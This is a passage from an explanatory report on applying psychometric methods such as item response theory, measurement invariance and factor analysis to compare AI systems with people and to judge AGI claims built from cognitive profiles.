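The curve has the same S-shape as ADeLe's, where *a* stood for ability. But ADeLe takes an item's difficulty from a rubric, while IRT estimates it from the answers.

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), which uses this model to check exam questions written by AI, explains that items with higher discrimination (*a*) are better at separating students whose ability is close to the item's difficulty. If *a* is 2, a student half a unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a student half a unit below has a 27% chance. If *a* is 0.5, their chances are 56% and 44%, so their answers reveal much less about which student is better.

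With *a* = 1, an average person (*θ* = 0) has a 90% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty −2.2 and a 10% chance for an item of difficulty 2.2, as in the memory test. When all items discriminate equally, the estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers, so the system with the reverse pattern gets an estimate of 0, the same as the average person.

However, the model also gives the probability of each pattern. An average person has about a 15% chance of getting exactly nine easy items and one hard one right. The chance of getting exactly one easy item and nine hard ones right is about 1 in 12 quadrillion. No value of *θ* makes the hard items easier than the easy ones, so the system doesn't fit the model at all, and its estimated ability of 0 is meaningless. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, cautions that psychologists can interpret the results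 of such a model only if its assumptions approximately hold, which they need to check carefully.

The review also explains that IRT lets testers estimate someone's ability from only some of the items, once they know the items' parameters accurately. An average person would get an estimate of around 0 from either half of the memory test, but the system would get −4.4 from the easy half and 4.4 from the hard half.

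### Items that change between groups

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes uniform DIF, in which the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. For example, a reasoning puzzle that involves spelling might have a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for language models. If its discrimination (*a*) is 1 for both groups, a person with an ability of 0 would have a 50% chance of solving it, and a model that reasons equally well would have a 27% chance. If the discrimination also differs between groups, the item may favour one group at low ability and the other at high ability.

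Differential item functioning (DIF) is hard to detect because, in the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If every item were one unit harder for machines, the scores would look exactly as they would if machines were one unit less able. To distinguish these cases, testers need anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult for both groups. That assumption is often reasonable for at least some items when both groups are students, but it is much less clear which items could anchor a comparison between people and language models.

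*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looked for differential item functioning (DIF) in language models' answers to the same questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, 31.8% did. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty. The study compared only machines, but if translation can change an item this much for a model, testers shouldn't assume that the item is equally difficult for models and people.

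*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compared AI models with 267 first-year students on a 21-question physics test. On one question, 87% of the students were right, while GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of its runs. The researchers traced the model's failure to the English translation it was working from. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's grasp of physics, but it would still lower the model's score by almost 5 percentage points.

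But an item can show DIF without being faulty. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics items for US schoolchildren. Many of the words associated with DIF came from small subject areas that the test was supposed to cover. If two groups are equally good at mathematics overall but one is worse at geometry, the geometry items will show DIF, and removing them would hide a real difference. Likewise, if a model does unexpectedly badly on memory items about the order of events, testers have to find out whether the wording is at fault or the model is bad at remembering order.

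### Which comparisons are safe

Psychologists distinguish several levels of measurement invariance, and each level permits more comparisons than the one before. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, start from a simple model of a test-taker's score on item *i*:

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ

Here *ξ* is the ability or trait, the loading *λ*ᵢ is how much the score rises with *ξ*, the intercept *α*ᵢ is the expected score when *ξ* is zero, and *ε*ᵢ is noise. The table uses the three levels that *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, used to check its questionnaires. The last column adds an analogy with two thermometers.

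| Level | What must match in the two groups | What testers can compare | Two thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which ability | The general structure of the abilities | One in Celsius, one in Fahrenheit |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly abilities are related to each other | One in Celsius, one in kelvin |
| Scalar | The structure, loadings and intercepts | The groups' average abilities | Both in Celsius |

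Metric invariance would let testers ask whether memory and reasoning go together as closely in models as in people, but not conclude that a model has a better memory than a person. It is like comparing Celsius with kelvin, where a rise of five degrees means the same on both scales but a reading of 20 doesn't. A percentile for an ability needs scalar invariance, since it ranks the system above some people and below others. Uniform DIF violates scalar invariance because it shifts the intercepts, even if all the loadings match.

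Full measurement invariance is stricter still. It requires the whole distribution of scores, including the noise, to be the same in both groups for test-takers with the same *ξ*.

Tests can fail these conditions even when only people take them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an analysis by Sokolov which found that a widely used index of people's values lacks measurement invariance across countries. Welzel, who created the index, rejects such strict requirements. So if invariance failed between people and machines, the comparison might still be useful, but the testers would have to show what it is useful for.

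### Do the same items trip up people and models?

Romero and colleagues consider the objection that difficulty works so differently in people and machines that no common scale is possible. They reply that people's and machines' errors are correlated, given a good proxy for difficulty, and they cite two studies. In Zhou and others (2024), which used simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, models' success fell along an ordinary logistic curve as measured difficulty rose. In METR's work on time horizons, the time people needed for a task accounted for most of the variation in models' average success.

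This is good evidence that tasks people find harder tend to be harder for models too. But a system could follow this trend and still do unexpectedly well or badly on many individual items.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult the same questions were for students and for language models. They gave 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading and both parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. Field tests had already shown how difficult students found each question. To estimate how difficult each question was for the models, they fitted an IRT model with equal discriminations to the models' answers. They then compared the models' order of difficulty with the students'. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was only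 0.13 on the medical exam, 0.39 on SAT mathematics, and about 0.3 on the Cambridge test and the other part of the SAT.

These correlations probably understate the similarity. For about three quarters of the 667 medical exam questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly. Those questions are nearly tied in difficulty for the models, so their ranking depends mostly on the errors of one or two weak models. Harder questions would give a fairer comparison.

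The mismatch was also almost entirely in one direction. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models. In the easiest third, at most 1.3% of the questions on any of the exams were answered wrongly by more than half of the models. Systems that fail the easy items and solve the hard ones therefore seem to be rare on exams like these. Other tests, such as Humanity's First Exam, deliberately include many items that are easy for people but that models fail, and under DeepMind's protocol every suite should include some. Including more of these items will lower the system's percentile.

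Models' answers are also a poor substitute for human data for estimating how difficult an item is for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a case in which simulated test-takers preserved the relative order of the items, but the difficulty estimates had a root-mean-square error of 1.90 on a scale from −2 to 2. With *a* = 1, an error of that size could put an average person's estimated chance of solving an item at 13% or 87% when the true chance is 50%.

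Another approach is to put people and machines into a single model with several abilities. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) does this for 155 players of a trivia game and about 70 AI systems, using 3,042 items. The model gives each test-taker five skills and each item five difficulties, and weights the difference between each skill and the matching difficulty by how relevant that skill is to the item. This showed a pattern that a single *θ* would have hidden. People did better on questions that required interpreting indirect clues, while AI systems such as GPT-4 Turbo did better on questions that asked for specific facts.

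The model assumes, however, that an item has the same difficulty and relevance for everyone. This assumption is measurement invariance, so the model can't establish it. Some of the human data is also inferred. Each item adds a clue to the previous one, and if a player answered correctly after two clues, for example, the researchers also recorded correct answers for the items with three or more. This may make people's answers look more orderly than they were.

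### Is there a general factor in language models?

In people, scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. Charles Spearman described this in 1904 and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables, called factors, that could explain such correlations. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single general component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

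Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and others analysed 29 models and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models and kept 591. They found a strong general factor but called it achievement rather than intelligence, because they saw little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor.

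| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |

These shares are higher than the human one, but this doesn't mean models are more generally intelligent than people. If psychologists tested children aged 6 to 16 together, vocabulary and running speed would be correlated because older children do better at both. Release dates have a similar effect on models' scores, and removing it lowered Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%.

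Model size could have the same effect. Kearns argues that the general factor in such analyses is often a proxy for size, and proposes a statistical model that separates the two. The question isn't settled, since *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors from benchmark results and found that size made little difference to seven of them.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

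When he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor conceals. But most of the negative average follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others, which produces an average correlation of around −0.25 even without any specialisation. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between MATH and GPQA Diamond, two difficult tests of mathematics and science, is more interesting, but it too comes from just 19 models.

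None of the analyses in the table compared the models' loadings with those of people who took the same tests, so they can't show whether people and models share a factor. Both groups could have a strong general factor for different reasons.

### The objection to human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop interpreting AI systems' scores on human tests as measures of human traits. In their view, designers calibrate a psychological test on a particular population, and its scores have no established meaning outside that population.

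They also think similar scores prove very little. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, people's averages often lie near the middle. A model that always gives the same answer can also average near the middle, because half of the statements may be scored in reverse.

The best evidence for the objection comes from such questionnaires. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet", so people's scores on the two kinds of statement are negatively correlated. *GYROval* cites a study by Meyer and others of 56 language models and 29 questionnaires, in which these correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The models tended to agree with both statements or with neither. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) concludes that models' apparent consistency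 comes from this response bias, and finds that difficulty with negated wording doesn't explain the bias.

Ability tests are less vulnerable than personality questionnaires because their questions have right answers, and a habit of agreeing won't produce many of those. The failure of the questionnaires is a reason to check ability tests for invariance, but it isn't evidence that ability tests would fail too.

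Checking for invariance would be difficult because it requires comparing groups, and a cognitive profile usually describes one system. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers haven't agreed on whether to treat a model as an individual or a population, or on what a representative sample of models would be. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, so they provide much less information than 4,500 unrelated people would.

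### Is performance all that matters?

Burnell and colleagues could reply that their taxonomy ignores mechanisms. If a system's memory is better than that of 80% of people, it may not matter whether it works the same way. For example, a company choosing between a person and a machine to transcribe recordings mostly cares how many words each gets wrong.

This is a good defence of comparing scores on a given set of tasks. "The system solved more of these 200 items than 80% of the sample" can be true without measurement invariance. But the memory test at the start of this section is a problem even for someone who cares only about performance. The system scored above the typical person on one mix of memory items and below on another, so using either result to rank its memory against people's requires a reason to prefer that mix.

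The reply is weaker still for abilities that nobody tested. With people, we constantly infer these from the abilities we did test. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do. A language model might do well on the exam and still invent cases, because our evidence for the link between the two abilities comes from people. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI had generated.

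Burnell and colleagues themselves make this kind of inference when they write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to perform well in many real-world contexts. A century of research on how test scores relate to work and education would support that prediction for a person with that profile, but for a machine the evidence has to come from machines. Zhou and colleagues have started to provide it. Their assessors learn from each model's own results and can predict its success on unfamiliar benchmarks without assuming that its abilities correlate as they do in people.

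The human baseline could help with the rest, because once several hundred people have taken a test, the testers know how hard each item is for people and can check whether a system's successes follow the same order. If they do, estimates of its ability from two halves of the items should roughly match. If the estimates are far apart, as with −4.4 and 4.4, the testers could report the system's results separately for easy and hard items instead of giving it a single percentile.

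## How is a cognitive profile built, and how precise is it?

To work out a system's percentile on a faculty, testers first combine its results on several tasks into one score, and do the same for every person in the human sample. How they combine the results can affect the percentile as much as the results themselves.

### Combining tasks into a faculty score

Suppose ten people and an AI system take two memory tasks. In one, they recall the names that go with 100 faces, and in the other, they answer 100 questions about a long story. All the numbers here are invented.

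| Test-taker | Names | Story | Simple average | Standardised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 74 | 47 | −1.4 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 78 | 54 | −0.7 |
| Person 3 | 35 | 71 | 53 | −1.3 |
| Person 4 | 45 | 80 | 62.5 | −0.2 |
| Person 5 | 50 | 77 | 63.5 | −0.4 |
| Person 6 | 55 | 84 | 69.5 | 0.4 |
| Person 7 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.1 |
| Person 8 | 70 | 82 | 76 | 0.6 |
| Person 9 | 80 | 86 | 83 | 1.2 |
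| Person 10 | 95 | 88 | 91.5 | 1.7 |
| **System** | 76 | 70 | 73 | −0.5 |

With a simple average, the system scores 73 and beats seven of the ten people, which puts it at the 70th percentile. But people's scores vary much more on the names (a standard deviation of 22) than on the story (5), so the ranking depends mostly on the names. The system did worse than everyone on the story, but this has little effect on its rank.

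The testers could instead standardise the scores by subtracting people's average on each task and dividing by the standard deviation. The system is one standard deviation above average on the names and two below on the story, so its standardised average is −0.5. It now beats only three people, so it falls to the 30th percentile.

Standardising gives both tasks equal weight, which is a mistake if people's story scores are close together only because the questions are too easy to show differences in ability. Burnell and colleagues leave the choice of method open. They call aggregating the task results the simplest approach, but suggest that a statistical model, such as one from item response theory, could be more robust. Testers should probably commit to a method before they see the system's results, because in this example they could otherwise choose whether the system is placed at the 30th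 or the 70th percentile.

### Scores from a statistical model

A statistical model can help when the same items require several abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, built one for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They gave the systems about 19,500 items from 22 benchmarks and had two language models rate what each item demands, using rubrics like ADeLe's. They then estimated each system's ability on eight dimensions. These are the averages across the six systems for five of them:

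| Dimension | Items that require it | Accuracy on those items | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The first four accuracies are almost the same because they come from almost the same items, so averaging can't show whether the systems are better at remembering facts or at planning. The model can show this because it measures whether failures become more common as items demand more of one ability.

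To do this, the model needs a rule for how abilities combine. Suppose an item makes a level-2 demand on both semantic memory and object permanence. A system with abilities of 5.6 and 0.3 exceeds one demand by 3.6 and falls short of the other by 1.7. If a strength can make up for a weakness, we can average the two margins, which gives 0.95 and a 72% chance of success. Prunty and colleagues use a rule that gives more weight to the weakest ability. It gives −1.0, or a 27% chance. (Both calculations leave out a constant that the model adds to every item.)

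Prunty and colleagues chose this rule by simulating 20 test-takers with known abilities and checking how well the model recovered them. The lowest correlation between true and estimated ability on any dimension was 0.61 with simple averaging of the margins and 0.76 with the chosen rule. However, the simulated test-takers followed whichever rule the model assumed, so this shows only that the model can recover abilities if its assumptions are right. The researchers acknowledge that they still have to find out whether real tasks work this way.

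The simulation also exposed a problem for comparisons with people. When each test-taker had a separate constant, the model recovered the shape of their profiles well (a correlation of 0.92) but recovered almost nothing of their overall level (0.12). Sharing one constant among all the test-takers raised the correlation for level to 0.98. Percentiles depend on level, so testers who wanted them from this model would have to assume that people and machines share a constant, which is close to assuming measurement invariance.

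### How wide is the interval?

Even if the testers agree on a scoring method, a percentile based on ten people is very imprecise. If a system beats three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population it would beat is about 7% to 65%.

Suppose 1,000 people take a 200-item memory test, and their scores are normally distributed with a mean of 74% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The system scores 70%, half a standard deviation below the mean, so it outperforms about 31% of people. If we knew the system's score exactly, sampling error among the 1,000 people would make its percentile uncertain by only about 3 percentile points either way.

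But the system's score is also an estimate. With 200 items, its 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%, which corresponds to the 10th to 62nd percentiles. Testing another 9,000 people would hardly narrow this percentile range. Using 800 items would narrow it to about the 18th to 46th percentiles, if the spread of people's scores stayed the same. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because a set of items that happened to be hard for everyone would lower people's scores as well as the system's.

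Here is the same calculation for four faculties, again with 200 invented items for each:

| Faculty | People's average | Standard deviation | System's score | Percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 74% | 8 | 70% | 31 | 10 to 62 |
| Reasoning | 60% | 12 | 78% | 93 | 85 to 98 |
| Attention | 85% | 6 | 73% | 2 | below 1 to 16 |
| Social cognition | 70% | 10 | 75% | 69 | 46 to 86 |

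The system is better than the median person at reasoning and worse at attention. The other two percentiles, 31 and 69, could both easily be on the other side of the median, so they don't establish a weakness or a strength. Percentiles are less precise near the middle because so many people have similar scores there. On the memory test, three extra points would move a system at the 50th percentile to the 65th, but would move one at the 98th only to the 99th.

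Burnell and colleagues say a profile should account for three main sources of uncertainty: task quality (poor prompts or a narrow range of tasks make the results less informative), construct validity, and randomness in the system's answers.

Running the system many times deals with stochasticity, but the other two can bias a score in ways that an interval based on the number of items won't show. For example, suppose the system misunderstood an ambiguous instruction and failed all 20 memory items that used it, but got 140 of the other 180 (78%) right. If it would have done equally well on the 20 with a clearer instruction, it belongs not at the 31st percentile but at about the 68th, which is outside the interval in the table.

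The list also leaves out the human sample, which may be too small or unrepresentative.

Burnell and colleagues would also record how quickly a system responds on every faculty. They don't count speed as an eleventh faculty because it depends partly on hardware and the network. Two systems with identical percentiles could therefore differ a lot in usefulness, for example if one takes a minute to book a flight and the other takes six hours.

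### DeepMind's three example profiles

The 2026 paper describes three hypothetical systems.

1. One scores below the human median on at least one faculty. It has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
2. One scores above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues write that it demonstrates the ability to match "at least 50% of the human sample".
3. One reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and can match almost anyone in the sample.

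For the strongest of these, the text refers to a chart whose caption describes a system that outperforms everyone in the sample. This is stricter than reaching the 99th percentile, which about ten people in a sample of 1,000 exceed.

The system matches 50% of the sample on each faculty separately. Half of the people have a worse memory than the system, and half reason worse, but these need not be the same people. The share of people it matches on all ten faculties at once is usually much lower than 50%.

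Consider a system exactly at the median on every faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, it would beat a given person on all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share is higher. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, it is exactly 1 in 11. The proof is short:

1. Give each person a general ability *G* and ten specific abilities *S*₁ to *S*₁₀. All 11 are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero.
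2. Let the person's score on faculty *i* be *G* + *S*ᵢ. Half of the variation in each score comes from *G*, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5.
3. The median on every faculty is zero, so the system scores zero on all ten. It beats the person on all ten if *G* + *S*ᵢ < 0 for every *i*, which means that −*G* is greater than every one of the *S*ᵢ.
4. −*G* has the same distribution as each *S*ᵢ and is independent of them, so any of the 11 numbers is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that it is −*G* is 1/11.

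The correlation of 0.5, assumed for convenience, seems roughly right. According to Krakauer, a single general component accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on different mental tests. If ten tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, that component's share is (1 + 9*r*)/10, so a share of 40% to 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 to 0.56.

| Correlation between faculties | Share of people the system beats on all ten |
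|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.33 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.56 | 11% |
| 1 | 50% |

So a system that scores at the median on every faculty would probably beat between 4% and 11% of people on all of them. The faculties themselves may be a little more strongly correlated than these figures suggest, because random errors in test scores make abilities look less related than they are. DeepMind's faculties may also overlap more, or less, than the tests behind Krakauer's figure.

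A system at the human median on all ten faculties isn't worse than people overall, because as many people are worse than it at everything as are better than it at everything. With a correlation of 0.5 between faculties, each group is about 9% of people, and the remaining 82% are better at some things and worse at others. Being above every median is therefore unusual for a person too. To beat half of all people on every faculty at once, the system would need much higher scores. The 95th percentile on each faculty would be enough whatever the correlations, because at most 5% of people could beat the system on any one faculty, so at most 50% could beat it on at least one of the ten.

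By the same argument, the claim about the 99th percentile is much safer. At most 1% of people beat that system on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten, and it outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten.

Measurement error also matters more when a profile requires all ten results to come out the same way. Suppose a system is truly at the 60th percentile on every faculty, and each score has a standard error of 0.4 of people's standard deviation, as on the invented memory test. The system has about a 74% chance of scoring above the median on any one faculty, but only about a 5% chance of doing so on all ten, if the errors are independent. Testers who checked only whether each percentile was above 50 would therefore report a weakness that the system doesn't have about 95% of the time. A system truly at the 84th percentile on every faculty would score above the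 median on all ten about 94% of the time.

### Precision at the top

Measuring high percentiles requires a large human sample because few people score that high. In a random sample of 100 people, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance that nobody reaches the population's 99th percentile. A system could then beat everyone in the sample without being in the top 1% of the population. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including someone from the top 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

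One person from the top 1% is not enough to locate the 99th percentile accurately. A sample of 1,000 people will contain ten such people on average, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

If a system beats all 1,000 people in the sample, its percentile there is 100, but people outside the sample might still beat it. If 0.3% of the population could, a sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them, so the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the system is above about the 99.7th percentile of the population.

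In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues consider requiring the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty. They say this would be a somewhat stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise as more people take the test. On the invented reasoning test, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of 100 people would typically score about 90% and the best of 1,000 about 99%. A system that scored 95% would therefore beat the best person in the smaller sample but not in the larger one.

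Percentiles also can't separate two systems that both outperform the whole sample. Suppose the best of 1,000 people can remember 300 random digits, one system can remember 400 and another 40,000. Both systems are at the 100th percentile, and the weaker one could improve a hundredfold without any change in its profile. Testers can report the number of digits alongside the percentile, or use a scale that continues past the best person, such as the one Romero and colleagues proposed. Either option requires items hard enough to measure the stronger system. In the battery that Prunty and colleagues assembled, no item made a level-5 demand on any of the eight dimensions, and few reached level 4, so the data provide little information about abilities far beyond that level.

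### Large human samples on single tests

Researchers have compared AI systems with large human samples on individual tests, especially tests of creativity. A common one is the Divergent Association Task, in which the test-taker names words that are as unrelated as possible. Software calculates how far apart the words are in meaning, so "cat" and "theorem" score higher than "cat" and "dog". Chen and Ding (2023) found in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people on this task and that the older GPT-3.5-turbo scored above the human average.

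GPT-4 got this result when it always chose the most probable continuation. Other models could score higher by choosing more randomly, but their results became less stable. A model's percentile on this task therefore depends on a setting with no obvious equivalent in people, and testers would have to report that setting with the score.

*Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) summarises a larger comparison by Bellemare-Pepin (2024) of nine models, including GPT-4, with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than people on the Divergent Association Task, but in creative writing, people did better on a measure of how well a text brings distant ideas together.

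With a sample of 100,000 people, a percentile of 96 would have a sampling error of only about 0.1 points. This precision doesn't help determine how creative GPT-4 was, because GPT-4 scored above people on one task and below them on the other. A combined score would depend on how much weight the testers gave each task, as with the names and the story.

In another study from the same summary, Haase and Hanel (2023) asked six chatbots and 100 people for unusual uses of everyday objects. The best chatbot was less creative than 9.4% of the people, which puts it at about the 91st percentile. For a sample of 100, the 95% interval runs from about the 85th to the 96th percentile. This interval does not account for how reliably the judges rated the answers.

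*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews later experiments of this kind and describes their findings as contradictory, with people ahead in some and machines in others. It attributes the contradictions mostly to differences in method. It also objects that comparing "humans" with "machines" is too simple, and divides its own human participants into more and less creative groups.

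None of these percentiles could be used directly in a cognitive profile. DeepMind's taxonomy has no faculty for creativity, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that testers can isolate and objectively measure it. They place one part of it, the ability to produce many distinct ideas, under executive functions. A high score for unrelated words would therefore be one of many results for that faculty, along with scores for planning and resisting distractions.

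### Has anyone published a real profile?

No one seems to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a real system. Prunty and colleagues probably came closest, profiling six real systems on their eight dimensions and giving a 95% interval for each estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average ability, at 3.70, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 3.38. The other four (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini) averaged about 2.6 to 2.9.

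The largest difference was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next system scored 2.37. This looks like a real advantage, since the typical standard deviation of a planning estimate was 0.19. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro in integrating information, 5.06 to 4.90, but estimates on that dimension had a standard deviation of about 0.38, so the gap isn't good evidence of a real difference.

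All six profiles had a similar shape, with high estimates for factual memory, language and social cognition, and low ones for object permanence and instrumental reasoning. The levels come from a separate rubric for each ability, and Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one rubric is as demanding as level 4 on another, so the profiles don't establish that these systems are better at social cognition than at reasoning about objects. People might have a profile of the same shape on these scales. A human baseline would settle this by showing whether an ability of 4 in social cognition is rarer among people than an ability of 1 in instrumental reasoning.

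The profile also lacks some results that DeepMind's taxonomy would need. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities and dropped two because the two language models that rated the items disagreed on how much of each capability an item required. One of the dropped capabilities combined attention with the ability to suppress a response. They merged the other 16 into eight because items tended to require several of them at once. Even then, the data couldn't fully separate object permanence from the other dimensions.

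One of the two raters, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the six systems under test. Prunty and colleagues argue that rating items is a different role from answering them, and they averaged Gemini's ratings with GPT-4o's. But if Gemini tends to misjudge the demands of the items it fails, its profile could still be biased. Using a rater from outside the six systems would remove this doubt.

They plan to give people selected items from the same collection, so that people and machines are scored on the same scales. The main obstacle is how many items a person can complete. At 200 items for each of ten faculties and one minute per item, a full profile would take each person about 33 hours, or 33,000 hours for a sample of 1,000. Testers could reduce the time each person spends by giving each faculty's test to a different 1,000 people. They would still get ten separate percentiles, but they could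 no longer count how many people the system beats on all ten, because nobody would have taken more than one test.

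## Can a cognitive profile settle whether a system is AGI?

A cognitive profile can count against the claim that a system is AGI, but it can't confirm the claim unless someone also says which profiles are good enough. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty is not AGI, but they don't name a profile that would show a system is AGI.

### Refuting and confirming

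Similarly, a car that fails the brake test in a ten-part inspection isn't fit for the road, however well it does on the other nine checks. A car that passes all ten is fit only if the checks cover everything that can make a car dangerous. In the same way, a system that does well on all ten faculties is generally intelligent only if general intelligence requires nothing else. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that the ten faculties are enough.

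Even refuting an AGI claim requires a definition of "lagging". If it means scoring below the human median on any of the ten faculties, most people would fail too. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of faculties, only one person in 11 scores above the median on all ten. With a lower bar, such as the 1st percentile on each faculty, at least 90% of people would pass, because at most 1% fall below it on each faculty.

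A weakness also has to be in an essential faculty to rule out general intelligence. A blind person would score close to zero on visual perception but can still be generally intelligent. Burnell and colleagues accept in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. An inability to learn is a much better reason to reject a claim of generality, because someone who couldn't learn anything new would need help with almost every unfamiliar task. Either weakness would appear in a profile as one low percentile out of ten, so testers have to decide beforehand which faculties a system can do without.

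### Averaging ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a system is AGI. They divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, score the system out of 10 on each, and add up the scores. A system that scores the full 100 points counts as AGI.

The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which describes human intelligence as a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, followed by broad abilities, such as visual processing, and then dozens of narrow ones, such as associative memory (linking previously unrelated pieces of information). Psychologists built the theory from over a century of factor analysis of mental tests, and most major individual intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

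| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% may not be the score of the best current systems.

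These scores measure how many of the tasks a model can do. They aren't percentiles, because no sample of people took the same tests. They also depend on the grader. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and expect that different people may reach different totals for the same system.

The total score also depends on the choice of weights. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as pointer fluency, which involves drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% of the total and the other nine domains shared the remaining 80% equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

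They also warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile alongside the score. Their own verdict avoids this problem because it requires 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. Averaging still matters to anyone who says that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, or who wants a lower pass mark, since a pass mark of 90% would make the system with amnesia an AGI.

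Very few people would get full marks, which is one reason to set a lower pass mark. It could be a minimum score in every domain instead of an overall total, so that people with ordinary weaknesses would pass while still excluding a system with amnesia.

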